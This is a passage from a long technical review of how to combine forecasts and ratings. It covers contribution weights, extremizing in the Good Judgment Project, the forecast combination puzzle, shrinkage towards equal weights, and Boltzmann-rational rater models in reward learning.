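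Contribution weights reduced the average Brier score by 28%. Dropping the people with negative contributions and averaging the rest equally reduced it by 17%, so about 60% of the gain came from deciding whom to include.

On average, weighting people by their own scores did worse than weighting them equally. Within the top group, weighting by score did slightly better than equal weighting on the typical event but sometimes failed badly. On the worst event, the combined forecast gave the actual outcome a probability of about 5%. Volunteers on this website chose which events to forecast, so someone could get a good score by choosing easy ones.

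If the crowd's average is usually too cautious, the contribution formula will tend to give a positive score to anyone who exaggerates in the direction the crowd is leaning, even if they know nothing extra. Part of the 28% may therefore come from making the averages more extreme, which an analyst can do while weighting everyone equally. Budescu and Chen's comparison didn't include an equal-weight average with that correction.

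In the stricter test on 90 new events, the model beat equal weights on 71 and lowered the average Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121. Budescu and Chen describe this as a 39% improvement, but those averages imply 26%. The benefit varied by subject. The score fell from 0.157 to 0.089 for 49 political events, hardly changed for 19 business events, and rose from 0.163 to 0.214 for 16 economic events.

### Professional forecasters and shorter records

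Budescu and Chen's second study used 13 years of the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which 90 professional forecasters assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation and economic growth. Each year's weights were based only on earlier years. For inflation, contribution weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 61.0 on the 100-point scale, which closes about 7% of the distance to a perfect score. For growth, the score rose from 53.4 to 54.5. Spreading the probability evenly over seven ranges would have earned 57.2, so the growth forecasts contained too little knowledge for any set of weights to help much.

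Like B in the example, 15 of the 76 inflation forecasters who had made at least ten forecasts scored worse on average than an even spread but still contributed positively to the crowd. Their contributions rose and fell over the years, so Budescu and Chen think these forecasters relied on economic signals that were useful only at certain times.

*Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on data from a multi-year geopolitical tournament. The method performed better when forecasters had trained in probabilistic reasoning or worked in teams. It still performed well when the researchers used forecasts from early, middle or late in a question's life, added hypothetical forecasters trying to do harm, removed forecasters at random, or shortened the record of past performance.

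Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, designed a statistical test of whether a set of weights is reliable enough to replace equal weights. They applied it to eight or nine of the European Central Bank's forecasters with long records. Contribution weights usually became reliable enough with fewer than 32 past forecasts per person for inflation, but needed at least 40 for unemployment. These numbers may be too low for ordinary use, because the test excluded the crisis years 2008 and 2009, when past performance might have been a poor guide.

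In their simulations, more than half of the comparisons between contribution weights and equal weights were inconclusive because the method produced equal weights. This makes the model safer than methods that calculate every weight from estimated errors and correlations, but it also means the model often gives the same result as equal weighting.

### The Good Judgment Project's algorithm

In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and other members of the Good Judgment Project compared prediction markets with prediction polls by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to one or the other. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities, alone or in teams, and receive Brier scores.

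Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls were more accurate than market prices once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. This comparison left out the project's best forecasters.

Atanasov and colleagues give the details of a later version of the algorithm:

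1. It keeps only the most recent forecasts on a question, which meant the latest 20% in ordinary teams in the fourth season.
2. It weights people mainly by past accuracy, using standardised Brier scores. People also get more weight if they update often, spend more time on the site, or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. In ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster got about 16 times the weight of the median one.
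3. It moves the weighted average away from 0.5, which forecasters call extremizing.

The extremizing formula turns an average probability *p* into

*pᵃ / ( pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ )*

The formula multiplies the log-odds by *a*, so the probability stays the same if *a* is 1. With the 1.5 that the project used for ordinary teams, 0.70 becomes 0.78 and 0.30 becomes 0.22.

The correction makes sense because people often know different things. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone with both would say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both forecasters had read the same article, however, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the combined forecast too high. The project therefore estimated *a* from earlier seasons. Its best forecasters worked in teams with one another,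 and their forecasts needed less correction (*a* = 1.32).

### How much does the weighting add?

Atanasov and colleagues compared the full algorithm with a simple average of everyone's latest forecast. The table gives the average scores on 136 questions in the fourth season. Each score is the sum of the squared errors for every possible answer, so for a yes/no question it is twice the Brier score used so far.

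| Team polls | Simple average | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (430 people) | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Elite forecasters (139 people) | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The full algorithm lowered the score by 11% for the ordinary forecasters and 6% for the elite. Those reductions include the effects of recency and extremizing, so weighting by past accuracy probably accounts for only part of them.

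Extremizing alone can help about as much. Some of the elite forecasters traded in a market, and their prices scored 0.173. Applying the formula with *a* at 1.32, the value that also worked best on the previous season's market prices, would have improved the score by 7%, to 0.161. Extremizing requires past questions with known answers, but nobody has to know which forecasters were good.

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested weighting, recency and recalibration separately and in every combination on the project's data. They predicted each event using settings learned from the other events. Recalibration alone did at least as well as combinations of two or three steps, except that the more complex versions gained slightly more information. When all three steps were combined, recalibration produced almost all of the reduction in bias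 and most of the gain in information. Weighting and recency mainly reduced noise, by roughly equal amounts.

This doesn't fully settle how much weighting by past accuracy helps, because the weights Satopää and colleagues used varied little with accuracy. They defined accuracy as one minus the average Brier score and raised it to a power between 0 and 1, so a perfect forecaster could get at most a third more weight than someone who always said 50%. The weights also depended on how often people updated their forecasts, which could vary much more. The project's own algorithm, with its 16-to-1 ratio, gave far more weight to the best forecasters, so weights that varied more with accuracy might have done better in this test.

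### Why a simple average does so well

Satopää and colleagues divide forecasting errors into bias, noise and lack of information. In their model, an event happens if a hidden quantity *Z\** is above zero, and each forecaster has an imperfect impression *Z* of that quantity. Bias is the difference between the averages of *Z* and *Z\**. Information is the covariance of *Z* with *Z\**, meaning how much the two move together. Noise is the variance left in *Z* after subtracting that covariance.

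Averaging greatly reduces random error. If ten people's random errors are independent and equally large, the variance of their average error is a tenth of one person's. But if all ten overestimate the chance of a coup by ten percentage points, so does their average. Averaging can also waste information, because it gives someone who has learned something new the same weight as someone who has made a random mistake.

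The tournament data fit this account. Thirty days before a question was resolved, averaging the forecasts of untrained people who had worked alone reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, so the net improvement was roughly 0.05. Much of the extra bias arises because probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so errors tend to pull confident forecasts towards the middle. Converting the probabilities to an unbounded scale, averaging them, and converting the result back removed nearly all of this problem. Large crowds did only slightly better than small ones.

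The remaining disagreements among the project's elite forecasters seem to have been mostly noise. A simple average of their forecasts did as well as the methods that used past performance, except shortly before a question resolved.

### Selecting a few good forecasters

At the end of each season, the Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of forecasters in each of its groups to become "superforecasters", the elite in the table above. A simple average of the 139 elite team members' forecasts scored 0.166, much better than the full algorithm's 0.203 with 430 ordinary forecasters. Choosing good forecasters therefore made more difference than using a sophisticated method to combine their forecasts. Even two elite teams, totalling 24 to 28 people, averaged 0.176.

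The elite crowd was better at telling the events that would happen from the ones that wouldn't. Extremizing can't achieve this, because it never changes which of two yes/no events looks more likely. Both crowds did about equally well on calibration, which is how close events called 70% likely come to happening 70% of the time.

However, the elite differed in more than selection. They worked alongside other strong forecasters, and the project invited them to workshops. It also didn't assign them at random to polls or markets. The market results make it less likely that teamwork explains the whole advantage, because traders worked independently and the elite market still scored 20% better than the ordinary one (0.173 against 0.215).

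Budescu and Chen found a similar pattern among the inflation forecasters. An equal-weight average of the six people with the highest past contributions scored 62.6. Weighting all the positive contributors by their contributions scored 61.0, and weighting everyone equally scored 57.9. In groups smaller than 16, equal weights beat contribution weights. With fewer than three people, accuracy fell below that of the whole crowd. Six was the best number in hindsight, so anyone choosing the size of a similar panel in advance should expect a smaller gain.

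Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, looked for a good sub-crowd among 61,635 players of an online fantasy football game based on the English Premier League. Each player manages a team of real footballers and each week names a captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked the players by their experience and results in earlier seasons, then counted their votes for captain in the 2012/13 season.

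Over the season, a typical manager's captains earned 212 points, while the whole crowd's most popular choices earned about 280. Every group of up to 10,000 of the highest-ranked managers earned more than 300. Yet 93% of the top 10,000 managers earned less than 300 with their own choices, so even the skilled managers benefited from voting together. Two standard ways of giving some managers' votes more weight raised these scores only slightly.

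Goldstein and colleagues explain the advantage of smaller groups with a simple model. The best voter is right 80% of the time, the 60th about 59%, and later voters approach 50%. If everyone has one vote, accuracy peaks at 61 voters. Adding more voters then lowers accuracy because their votes are nearly random, and a crowd of thousands eventually does worse than the best voter alone. With exact log-odds weights, extra voters would never lower accuracy, because those close to 50% would get almost no weight. A cutoff roughly approximates those weights and only requires the analyst to sort people into two groups.

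### Tests since 2025

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging several independent AI forecasts was far more accurate than using a single forecast, and that small changes to the averaging rule did not meaningfully improve accuracy. A supervising AI agent that examined the disagreements and tried to resolve them did substantially better than the average. If the forecasts come from equally capable agents, weighting them by past accuracy may help little, but the reasons they disagree can still be informative.

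Averaging can reduce accuracy when evaluators differ a lot in skill. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and AI models ranked business ventures before the results were known. Combining their rankings rarely beat the best individual evaluator, and adding weaker evaluators often made the result worse. Choosing the best model did better than simple averaging or voting, but identifying that model in advance requires a track record from earlier forecasts.

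A person's current forecast also contains some evidence about its quality. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which combined thirty forecasts per question, found that the median generally beat the mean, as one would expect if a few extreme forecasts were distorting the average. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use both kinds of evidence. In the simplest version of their method, the analyst starts with weights *sᵢ* based on past performance and chooses final weights *wᵢ* that minimise

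*Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − m)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)²*

Here *μᵢ* is a person's current forecast and *m* is the centre of the crowd's forecasts. The first sum penalises giving a lot of weight to someone whose forecast is far from *m*, and the second penalises moving far from the track-record weights. λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Someone with an excellent record can therefore keep a high weight despite an unusual forecast, but someone with a poor record and an unusual forecast gets very little weight.

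Su and colleagues tested the approach on forecasts of Walmart's sales and of the US economy. It beat the leading methods that used only past performance and those that used only current forecasts, including when forecasters joined and left over time. It performed consistently well when past performance and current forecasts both substantially influenced the weights, and it tended to rely more on past performance as the number of forecasters grew. Its treatment of outliers is almost the opposite of that in Budescu and Chen's method, which rewards people who disagreed with the crowd and were right. Without a track record, it is hard to know whether an unusual forecast is a mistake or the most valuable one in the group.

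## When do equal weights beat learned weights?

Economists noticed the surprising accuracy of the simple average long before the forecasting tournaments. In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out which weights minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast. Analysts who estimate those weights from past data have since often found that a simple average predicts new outcomes better. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, trace this problem to a 1989 review by Clemen, who later tested the classical model. They trace its name, the forecast combination puzzle, to a 2004 article by James Stock and Mark Watson.

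It is puzzling that equal weights can beat learned weights, because an analyst who knew the optimal weights would do at least as well with them, on average, as with equal weights. The usual explanation is that the analyst has to estimate the optimal weights, and the estimation errors reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it.

### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose two people forecast the same number, such as next year's inflation rate. Their errors average zero over time, have variances σ₁² and σ₂², and have a correlation of ρ. The analyst gives the first forecast a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*. The error of the combined forecast then has a variance of

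*V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂*

Because the errors average zero, this variance is also the expected squared error, so lower is better. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

*w\* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)*

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If we call it *D*, the first formula becomes

*V(w) = V(w\*) + D(w − w\*)²*

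The cost of using the wrong weight is therefore *D* times the squared distance from the best one.

If two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the first is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, which gives the weighted average a variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. Here *D* is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and equal weights differ from the best weight by 0.1, so they add 2.5 × 0.1² = 0.025 to the variance.

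A learned weight will sometimes be closer to 0.6 than that and sometimes further, depending on how lucky the forecasters were while the analyst was scoring them. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that if the learned weight varies independently of the new errors, its randomness adds *D* × var(*w*) to the variance. In the example, this equals 0.025 when the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the weight varies more than that, equal weights do better, even if the learned weight is right on average.

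The simplest estimate of the weight is *s₂²/(s₁² + s₂²)*, where each *s²* is a forecaster's average squared error so far. If the errors are normally distributed, this estimate has a standard deviation of roughly 2*w\**(1 − *w\**)/√*n* after *n* forecasts from each person. That is 0.48/√*n* here, which falls to 0.1 at about 23 forecasts. Collecting that many in a quarterly survey would take the analyst nearly six years, and the learned weight would then only match equal weights.

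The answer depends heavily on how much the two forecasters differ. The next table keeps the first forecaster's error variance at 1 and changes the second's:

| Second forecaster's error variance | Best weight on the first | Variance with equal weights | Variance with the best weight | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.525 | 0.524 | about 440 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.545 | about 120 |
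| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.600 | about 23 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.750 | 0.667 | about 7 |

When two people forecast almost equally well, an analyst needs hundreds of forecasts to learn a weight worth using, and even that weight would hardly improve the result. When one person's error variance is twice the other's, seven forecasts are enough. The same pattern holds for right-or-wrong answers.

### Correlations are expensive to estimate

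In practice, forecasters' errors are correlated, and the formula for the best weight includes that correlation. Estimating the correlation makes the weight much noisier. Suppose two forecasters each have an error variance of 1, their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and each has made 25 past forecasts. A weight based only on their estimated error variances has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Estimating the correlation too raises the standard deviation to about 0.30.

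*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. It also re-examines a study by Stock and Watson in which the simple average performed best. According to Claeskens and colleagues, Smith and Wallis concluded that the simple average's advantage in that study had "no practical significance".

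Claeskens and colleagues ran a similar simulation a million times, with 30 past observations available for learning the weights. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the simple average had an error variance of 1.032. Learned weights that ignored the correlation did almost as well, at 1.034, but those that included it did worse, at 1.067. When one forecast had more than twice the other's error variance, the simple average had an error variance of 2.706, and learned weights did better, at 2.320 without the correlation and 2.284 with it.

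High correlations can also produce strange weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that the less accurate forecaster should get a negative weight if the correlation is greater than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With variances of 1 and 1.5, the weight is negative when the correlation is above about 0.82. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are about 1.35 and −0.35. This makes sense in theory, because the less accurate forecast helps reveal the error the two have in common. But a small mistake in the estimated correlation would change the weights a lot.

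### When everyone makes the same mistake

Estimation error matters more because even good weights often bring only small gains. *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) explains why. Each forecaster's error combines a shock that nobody could have foreseen, such as a sudden oil embargo, with an individual mistake. The shock affects every forecast equally, so it doesn't change which weights are best, and no set of weights that adds up to 1 can reduce it.

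Suppose we add a shared shock with a variance of 4 to the errors in the first example. The best weight is still 0.6, but the combined error variance is now 4.600 with that weight and 4.625 with equal weights. The gain from using the best weight falls from 4% to about 0.5%.

The shock also makes the weights harder to learn. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, use the approximation that estimating *m* weights by regression from *T* past observations raises the expected squared error by a fraction (*m* − 1)/*T*. In this example, the shock raises the number of past forecasts the regression needs to match equal weights from about 24 to 184. Ignoring the correlation reduces that number to about 25, but the shock makes the two people look almost equally accurate, so their weights come out near 0.52 and 0.48. These can capture only about two-fifths of the possible gain.

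Elliott showed this effect with three simulated forecasters, one of whom was much better than the others and deserved 75% of the weight. When the shared shock had a standard deviation of 1, the simple average's squared error was 26% higher than that of the learned weights. At 2 it was 8% higher. At 4 the simple average was slightly better, even though the learned weight on the best forecaster still averaged 75% and a statistical test on the full record rejected equal weights 36% of the time. An analyst can therefore have good evidence that one person is better and still gain nothing by giving that person more weight.

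If this is right, averaging should do relatively better on harder questions. The distant future is usually harder to predict, so Elliott tested this by comparing shorter- and longer-range forecasts of seven US economic series, made with three simple methods. For unemployment, the simple average's squared error was 14% higher than that of learned weights one quarter ahead, but only 3% higher a year ahead. For GDP, the two were nearly equal one quarter ahead, and the simple average was 13% better a year ahead. Inflation and imports did not fit the theory as clearly, and most of the differences between the simple average and learned weights were not statistically significant.

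Elliott and Liao studied real GDP forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. After they used a statistical model to remove the shared shock, the remaining errors were still positively correlated for every pair of forecasters they examined. Most pairs also had similar error variances. They then simulated many groups with these features, and optimal weights usually improved on the simple average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, which a quarterly survey would take 25 years to collect, the expected loss in accuracy from estimating the weights is 6%, more than nearly all the possible gains.

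These simulations also assumed that nobody's best weight was negative. When Elliott and Liao dropped that assumption, learned weights often won. In one set of simulations, the simple average's squared error for seven forecasters was about 5% higher than that of the learned weights. The result favoring averaging therefore explains groups of similar professionals well, but it doesn't prove that averaging is best in general.

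Equal weights can be optimal even when people differ in skill. Chan and Pauwels show that this happens when each person's error variance and covariances with everyone else add up to the same total. For example, say forecaster A has an error variance of 1, while B and C each have 1.5. A's errors have a covariance of 0.5 with B's and with C's, but B's and C's errors are uncorrelated. The total is 2 for each person, so all three should get equal weight. A's greater accuracy is offset by the correlation between A's errors and those of both other forecasters.

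### Do real forecasters show the same pattern?

The European Central Bank's survey is a useful test because several research teams have used it. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried many methods, including weights based on past performance, averages that drop extreme forecasts, and least-squares estimates of the optimal weights. Few of these methods beat the simple average out of sample for economic growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but the researchers warned against assuming it would last.

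That warning came from a correction for the number of methods they had tried. If 20 useless methods were tested independently at the usual 5% level, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look significantly better than the average. *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (Kenny, Genre and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, had reported that the improvement for inflation appeared significant even after such a correction. The published article's more cautious conclusion suggests that the result is fragile.

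Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, used the same survey but allowed no negative weights. They learned the weights from the latest five years of data. Their inflation forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for equal weights, a statistically significant difference. For growth, equal weights did slightly better, at 2.76 against 2.80, but that difference could easily be chance. They suggest the gains were modest because the forecasters made such similar predictions.

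Budescu and Chen's results from this survey followed the same pattern, though their conclusion seems more optimistic. Contribution weights helped with inflation and did little for growth. Much of the difference in the teams' conclusions comes from how they judged success. Budescu and Chen mainly compared their own method with equal weights, while Genre and colleagues asked whether the best of many methods might have won by luck. Budescu and Chen's quarterly results are also less independent than they look, because they covered annual inflation rates. The periods overlap, so one surprise can affect several results in a row.

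Another difference is that Budescu and Chen combined the probabilities that forecasters gave to seven ranges of inflation, whereas least-squares methods like those in Genre and colleagues' study combine single numbers. Overconfidence in a good central guess hurts a forecaster's score only if they have to state probabilities. Of the 76 inflation forecasters with at least ten forecasts, 39 scored worse than an even spread of probability over the seven ranges and also made the crowd's forecast worse on average. Dropping everyone with a negative contribution and weighting the rest equally produced about four-fifths of the gain from contribution weights.

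This can't be the whole explanation, because Conflitti and colleagues also found an improvement in single-number forecasts of inflation. Together, the studies suggest that learned weights had a real but modest advantage for inflation during the survey's first dozen years, but they give little reason to expect the same for growth.

The US data are less favourable to learned weights. Elliott and Liao examined all 6,648 trios of GDP forecasters who had answered the survey together in more than 40 quarters. In about half of the trios, learned weights did worse out of sample than the simple average. The trios share many members, so they provide much less evidence than 6,648 separate groups would. But they show that 40 quarters of data don't guarantee an advantage for learned weights, even with only three people.

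A small test can also favor the worse forecast by chance. Chan and Pauwels simulated a process with a known equation and compared the best possible forecast with a simple average of two worse ones. When the test covered only five outcomes, the simple average appeared to win more than 40% of the time. Chance can therefore explain why averaging won in a particular study, but not why it would keep winning across many studies, because the better forecast still came out ahead more often.

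### Dawes and equal weights for predictors

Psychologists found something similar when predicting people's behaviour from several pieces of information. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared regression with a cruder method, in which the analyst decides which predictors matter and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, puts them on a common scale, and adds them up with equal weights.

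In Dawes's comparison, equal-weight totals correlated 0.60 with graduate students' actual grades, while regression weights tested on new cases correlated 0.57. For professors' later ratings of students, the figures were 0.48 and 0.38. But regression did clearly better, by 0.46 to 0.34, at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis using a personality test. The regression weights for that task were based on much more data, with more than 800 people compared with about a hundred in the student data.

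Dawes combined different kinds of information, such as test scores and past grades, rather than several people's answers to the same question. But the equal-weight method still relied on expertise, because someone had to choose the predictors and know whether a higher value of each one predicted a higher or lower outcome. A panel organiser does something similar by carefully choosing whom to invite and then weighting everyone's answers equally.

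### Conditions that favour each side

| Condition | Equal weights tend to win when | Learned weights tend to win when |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of skill | Raters are about equally accurate | A few raters are much better or worse than the rest |
| Length of record | Each rater has few scored answers | Each rater has many scored answers |
| Stability | The ranking of raters keeps changing | The same people stay ahead |
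| Number of raters | There are many weights to estimate from little data | There are few weights, or the record only has to identify poor raters |
| Shared errors | Most of the error affects everyone equally | Most errors are individual, or some raters nearly duplicate one another |
| Test and target questions | The scored questions need different skills | The scored questions closely resemble the ones that matter |

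The number of calibration questions needed depends on how much the experts differ. Ten or twenty would be too few if the experts were nearly equal, but can be enough when they differ as widely as those in Cooke and colleagues' panels.

Instability can do more harm than the break-even calculation suggests. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, if the analyst learns the ideal weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the two forecasters then swap places, the error variance is 0.700, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. The analyst loses 0.075 if the ranking reverses and gains only 0.025 if it holds. Learned weights therefore beat equal weights on average only if the ranking holds more than three-quarters of the time.

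This may be why learned weights do better in simulations than in practice. In *Forecast Combinations in a DSGE-VAR Lab*, Bates and Granger's weights generally beat equal weights on data from a simulated economy, but simple averaging did best on real data. A simulated economy can follow the same rules throughout, while in a real one, a method that worked well before a financial crisis may stop working afterwards. Still, Elliott notes that few studies have formally shown that the best weights change over time, so instability is a plausible but not well-tested explanation.

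Learned weights can also fail when the questions change. Budescu and Chen found that 27% of the European forecasters had a positive contribution for both inflation and growth, while 41% had a positive contribution for only one of the two. Weights learned from inflation forecasts would therefore have favoured many people who made the growth forecasts worse, even though both tasks involve the same economy.

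Weights are harder to estimate in a larger group, but they also matter less, because averaging already removes most of the independent errors. Elliott and Liao prove that the gap in accuracy between the average and the optimal combination shrinks to zero as the group grows, provided that no single pattern of shared mistakes grows with the group.

The exception is a group with many near-copies, where learned weights can beat equal weights. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasters, two with independent errors and six who gave almost the same forecast as one another. The best method in this case is to average the two independent forecasters and ignore the other six. With 100 past observations, the simple average of all eight had a squared error of 1.735, and regression weights reduced it to 1.614. A third method, which finds the subset with the best past average and weights its members equally,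 reduced it to 1.530, close to the minimum of 1.500. However, this simulation suited the subset method perfectly. For randomly generated groups of seven similar forecasters, the simple average had the lower error, 1.427 compared with 1.464 for the subset method.

### Shrinking learned weights towards equality

An analyst doesn't have to choose between the two extremes. Shrinkage moves each learned weight part of the way towards equality:

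*wᵢ = λŵᵢ + (1 − λ)/m*

Here *ŵᵢ* is rater *i*'s learned weight, *m* is the number of raters, and λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives equal weights, and setting it to 1 keeps the learned weights.

For two forecasters, the parabola also gives the best λ. Let *d* be the distance between the best weight and one half, and let *v* be the variance of the learned weight. If the learned weight is right on average and independent of the new errors, the best choice is

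*λ = d² / (d² + v)*

With error variances of 1 and 1.5, *d* is 0.1. The next table shows the expected results as the record grows:

| Past forecasts per person | Standard deviation of the learned weight | Best λ | Equal weights | Learned weights | Shrunk weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.620 |
| About 23 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| About 90 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.606 | 0.605 |

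Shrinkage helps most when the two extremes are about equally good. At that break-even point, weights halfway between them capture half of the possible gain. In theory, the best λ always does at least as well as either extreme, but choosing it requires knowing how much the forecasters differ, which is what the analyst is trying to learn. A rough choice can still be good enough. In this example, shrunk weights with λ fixed at 0.5 beat equal weights after about eight past forecasts, compared with 23 for unshrunk weights.

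Elliott and Liao's simulations include a version of shrinkage, with mixed results. In a group of eight forecasters where the best method was to average five of them, shrinkage had a squared error of 1.217, slightly better than equal weights (1.228) and regression weights (1.237). When the best method was to average only two of the eight, its error was 1.527, better than equal weights (1.552) but worse than regression weights (1.480), because it pulled the weights too far towards equality. For randomly generated groups of similar forecasters, shrinkage was almost indistinguishable from the simple average.

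The evidence from real forecasts is also mixed. Elliott cites a 2006 review by Allan Timmermann, which found that shrinkage can outperform the simple average in practice. But Genre and colleagues tested methods that included a form of shrinkage, and few of them beat the simple average for growth or unemployment.

Conflitti and colleagues also describe their ban on negative weights as a kind of shrinkage, because it keeps the weights from becoming extreme, but it doesn't pull them towards equality. For inflation, their method gave all the weight to between two and five of the 63 forecasters, and the ones chosen could change from one survey to the next. Its success with inflation is therefore little evidence of whether shrinking towards equal weights would have worked. Elliott expects shrinkage to add little to the simple average when a large shared shock makes up most of the error, since even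 the ideal weights would hardly improve on that average.

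## How does reward learning infer a rater's rationality?

Most preferences can't be checked against a later outcome, so reward learning usually estimates people's reliability from their choices. It assumes that each option has a true reward, a number for how good it is, and that people pick the better option more often when the gap in reward is larger. An analyst can then use many choices to estimate both the rewards and each person's consistency.

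### The Boltzmann model

The standard version of this assumption is the Boltzmann-rational rater. If options *i* and *j* have rewards *R(i)* and *R(j)*, the rater chooses *i* with probability

*P(i over j) = exp(βR(i)) / [exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(i) − R(j)]))*

The rationality parameter β, or beta, sets how consistent the rater is. A rater with a beta of zero chooses at random, and one with a very large beta almost always picks the better option. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. The table shows how often two raters pick the better option:

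| Gap in reward | Rater with β = 0.85 | Rater with β = 2.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 93% | 99.9% |

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) call this the dominant model in the safety training of language models. They think it works well because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

Some raters make mistakes for other reasons. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also describes an annotator who sometimes pays full attention and otherwise answers at random. Someone who pays attention 40% of the time would pick the better answer in only 70% of comparisons, even when the difference is obvious. No single beta describes this person, because an analyst would estimate 0.85 from comparisons with a gap of 1 but 0.28 from easier ones with a gap of 3.

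Most chatbot training doesn't estimate betas. The standard formula for training a reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has no term for the rater, which is equivalent to giving every rater a beta of 1. Freedman and colleagues point out that nearly all deployed systems treat feedback as if it came from a single person. Yet in three well-known projects that made this assumption, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

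### Why a low beta works like a low weight

To drop that assumption, the analyst gives each rater *k* a separate beta but keeps one reward function for everyone. The log-likelihood of all the choices is then

*ln L = − Σ ln( 1 + exp( −βₖ [R(chosen) − R(rejected)] ) )*

The sum runs over every comparison, and *k* is the rater who made it. The analyst looks for the rewards and betas that make *ln L* as large as possible, usually by starting with a guess and improving it in small steps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, work out how each choice affects those steps. A choice pushes the estimated gap in favour of the chosen option by an amount proportional to

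*βₖ × (1 − the probability that the current estimates give to that choice)*

If two answers have the same estimated reward, each has a one-half probability of being chosen. The push from a rater's choice is then 1.10 for the rater with a beta of 2.20 and 0.42 for the rater with a beta of 0.85.

The difference grows when a choice is surprising. Suppose the current estimates put answer A ahead of answer B by 1, but a rater picks B. The push towards B is 1.98 if the rater is the more rational one and 0.59 if the rater is the less rational one. If the rater picks A, as expected, the pushes towards A are 0.22 and 0.25 respectively, so the less rational rater's choice has slightly more effect. A low beta therefore mainly limits how far a rater can move the estimate by contradicting it.

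Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, do the same thing with probabilities. They start with a belief about the rewards and update it after each choice, using the beta of the rater who made it. If A is equally likely to be better or worse than B by 1, a vote for A from the more rational rater changes the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of A, while a vote from the less rational rater changes them to 7 to 3. Barnett and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows every rater's beta, and prove that if all the betas are positive and finite, the belief converges on the true rewards as raters answer more random queries.

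Beta is also closely related to the log-odds weights that Nitzan and Paroush proved best for votes between two options. In the Boltzmann model, the log-odds that a rater picks the better option equal beta times the gap. The gap is the same for everyone who judges the same pair, so the best weights are proportional to the raters' betas, again assuming the raters err independently. One rater with a beta of 2.20 should therefore outvote two with betas of 0.85 (1.70 in total) but not three (2.55 in total).

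Giving everyone the same beta can also distort the estimated gaps between rewards. Suppose half the raters have a beta of 2.20 and half have 0.85. On average, they pick the better option 80% of the time when the gap is 1 and 96% of the time when it is 3. An analyst who assumes everyone has a beta of 1 would estimate the gaps as 1.39 and 3.25, so the larger gap would look only 2.3 times as large as the smaller one. Collecting more choices wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from the assumption.

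Xu, Tan and colleagues found this problem in simulations in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026). When they ignored differences between raters, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that stayed biased. With a separate beta for each rater, the intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time.

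### What the choices cannot reveal

Beta and the reward gap appear in the formula only as a product. If the analyst doubles every reward and halves every beta, the model predicts the same choices. The data can therefore show that one rater's beta is 2.6 times another's, but not whether the two betas are 2.20 and 0.85 or 22 and 8.5.

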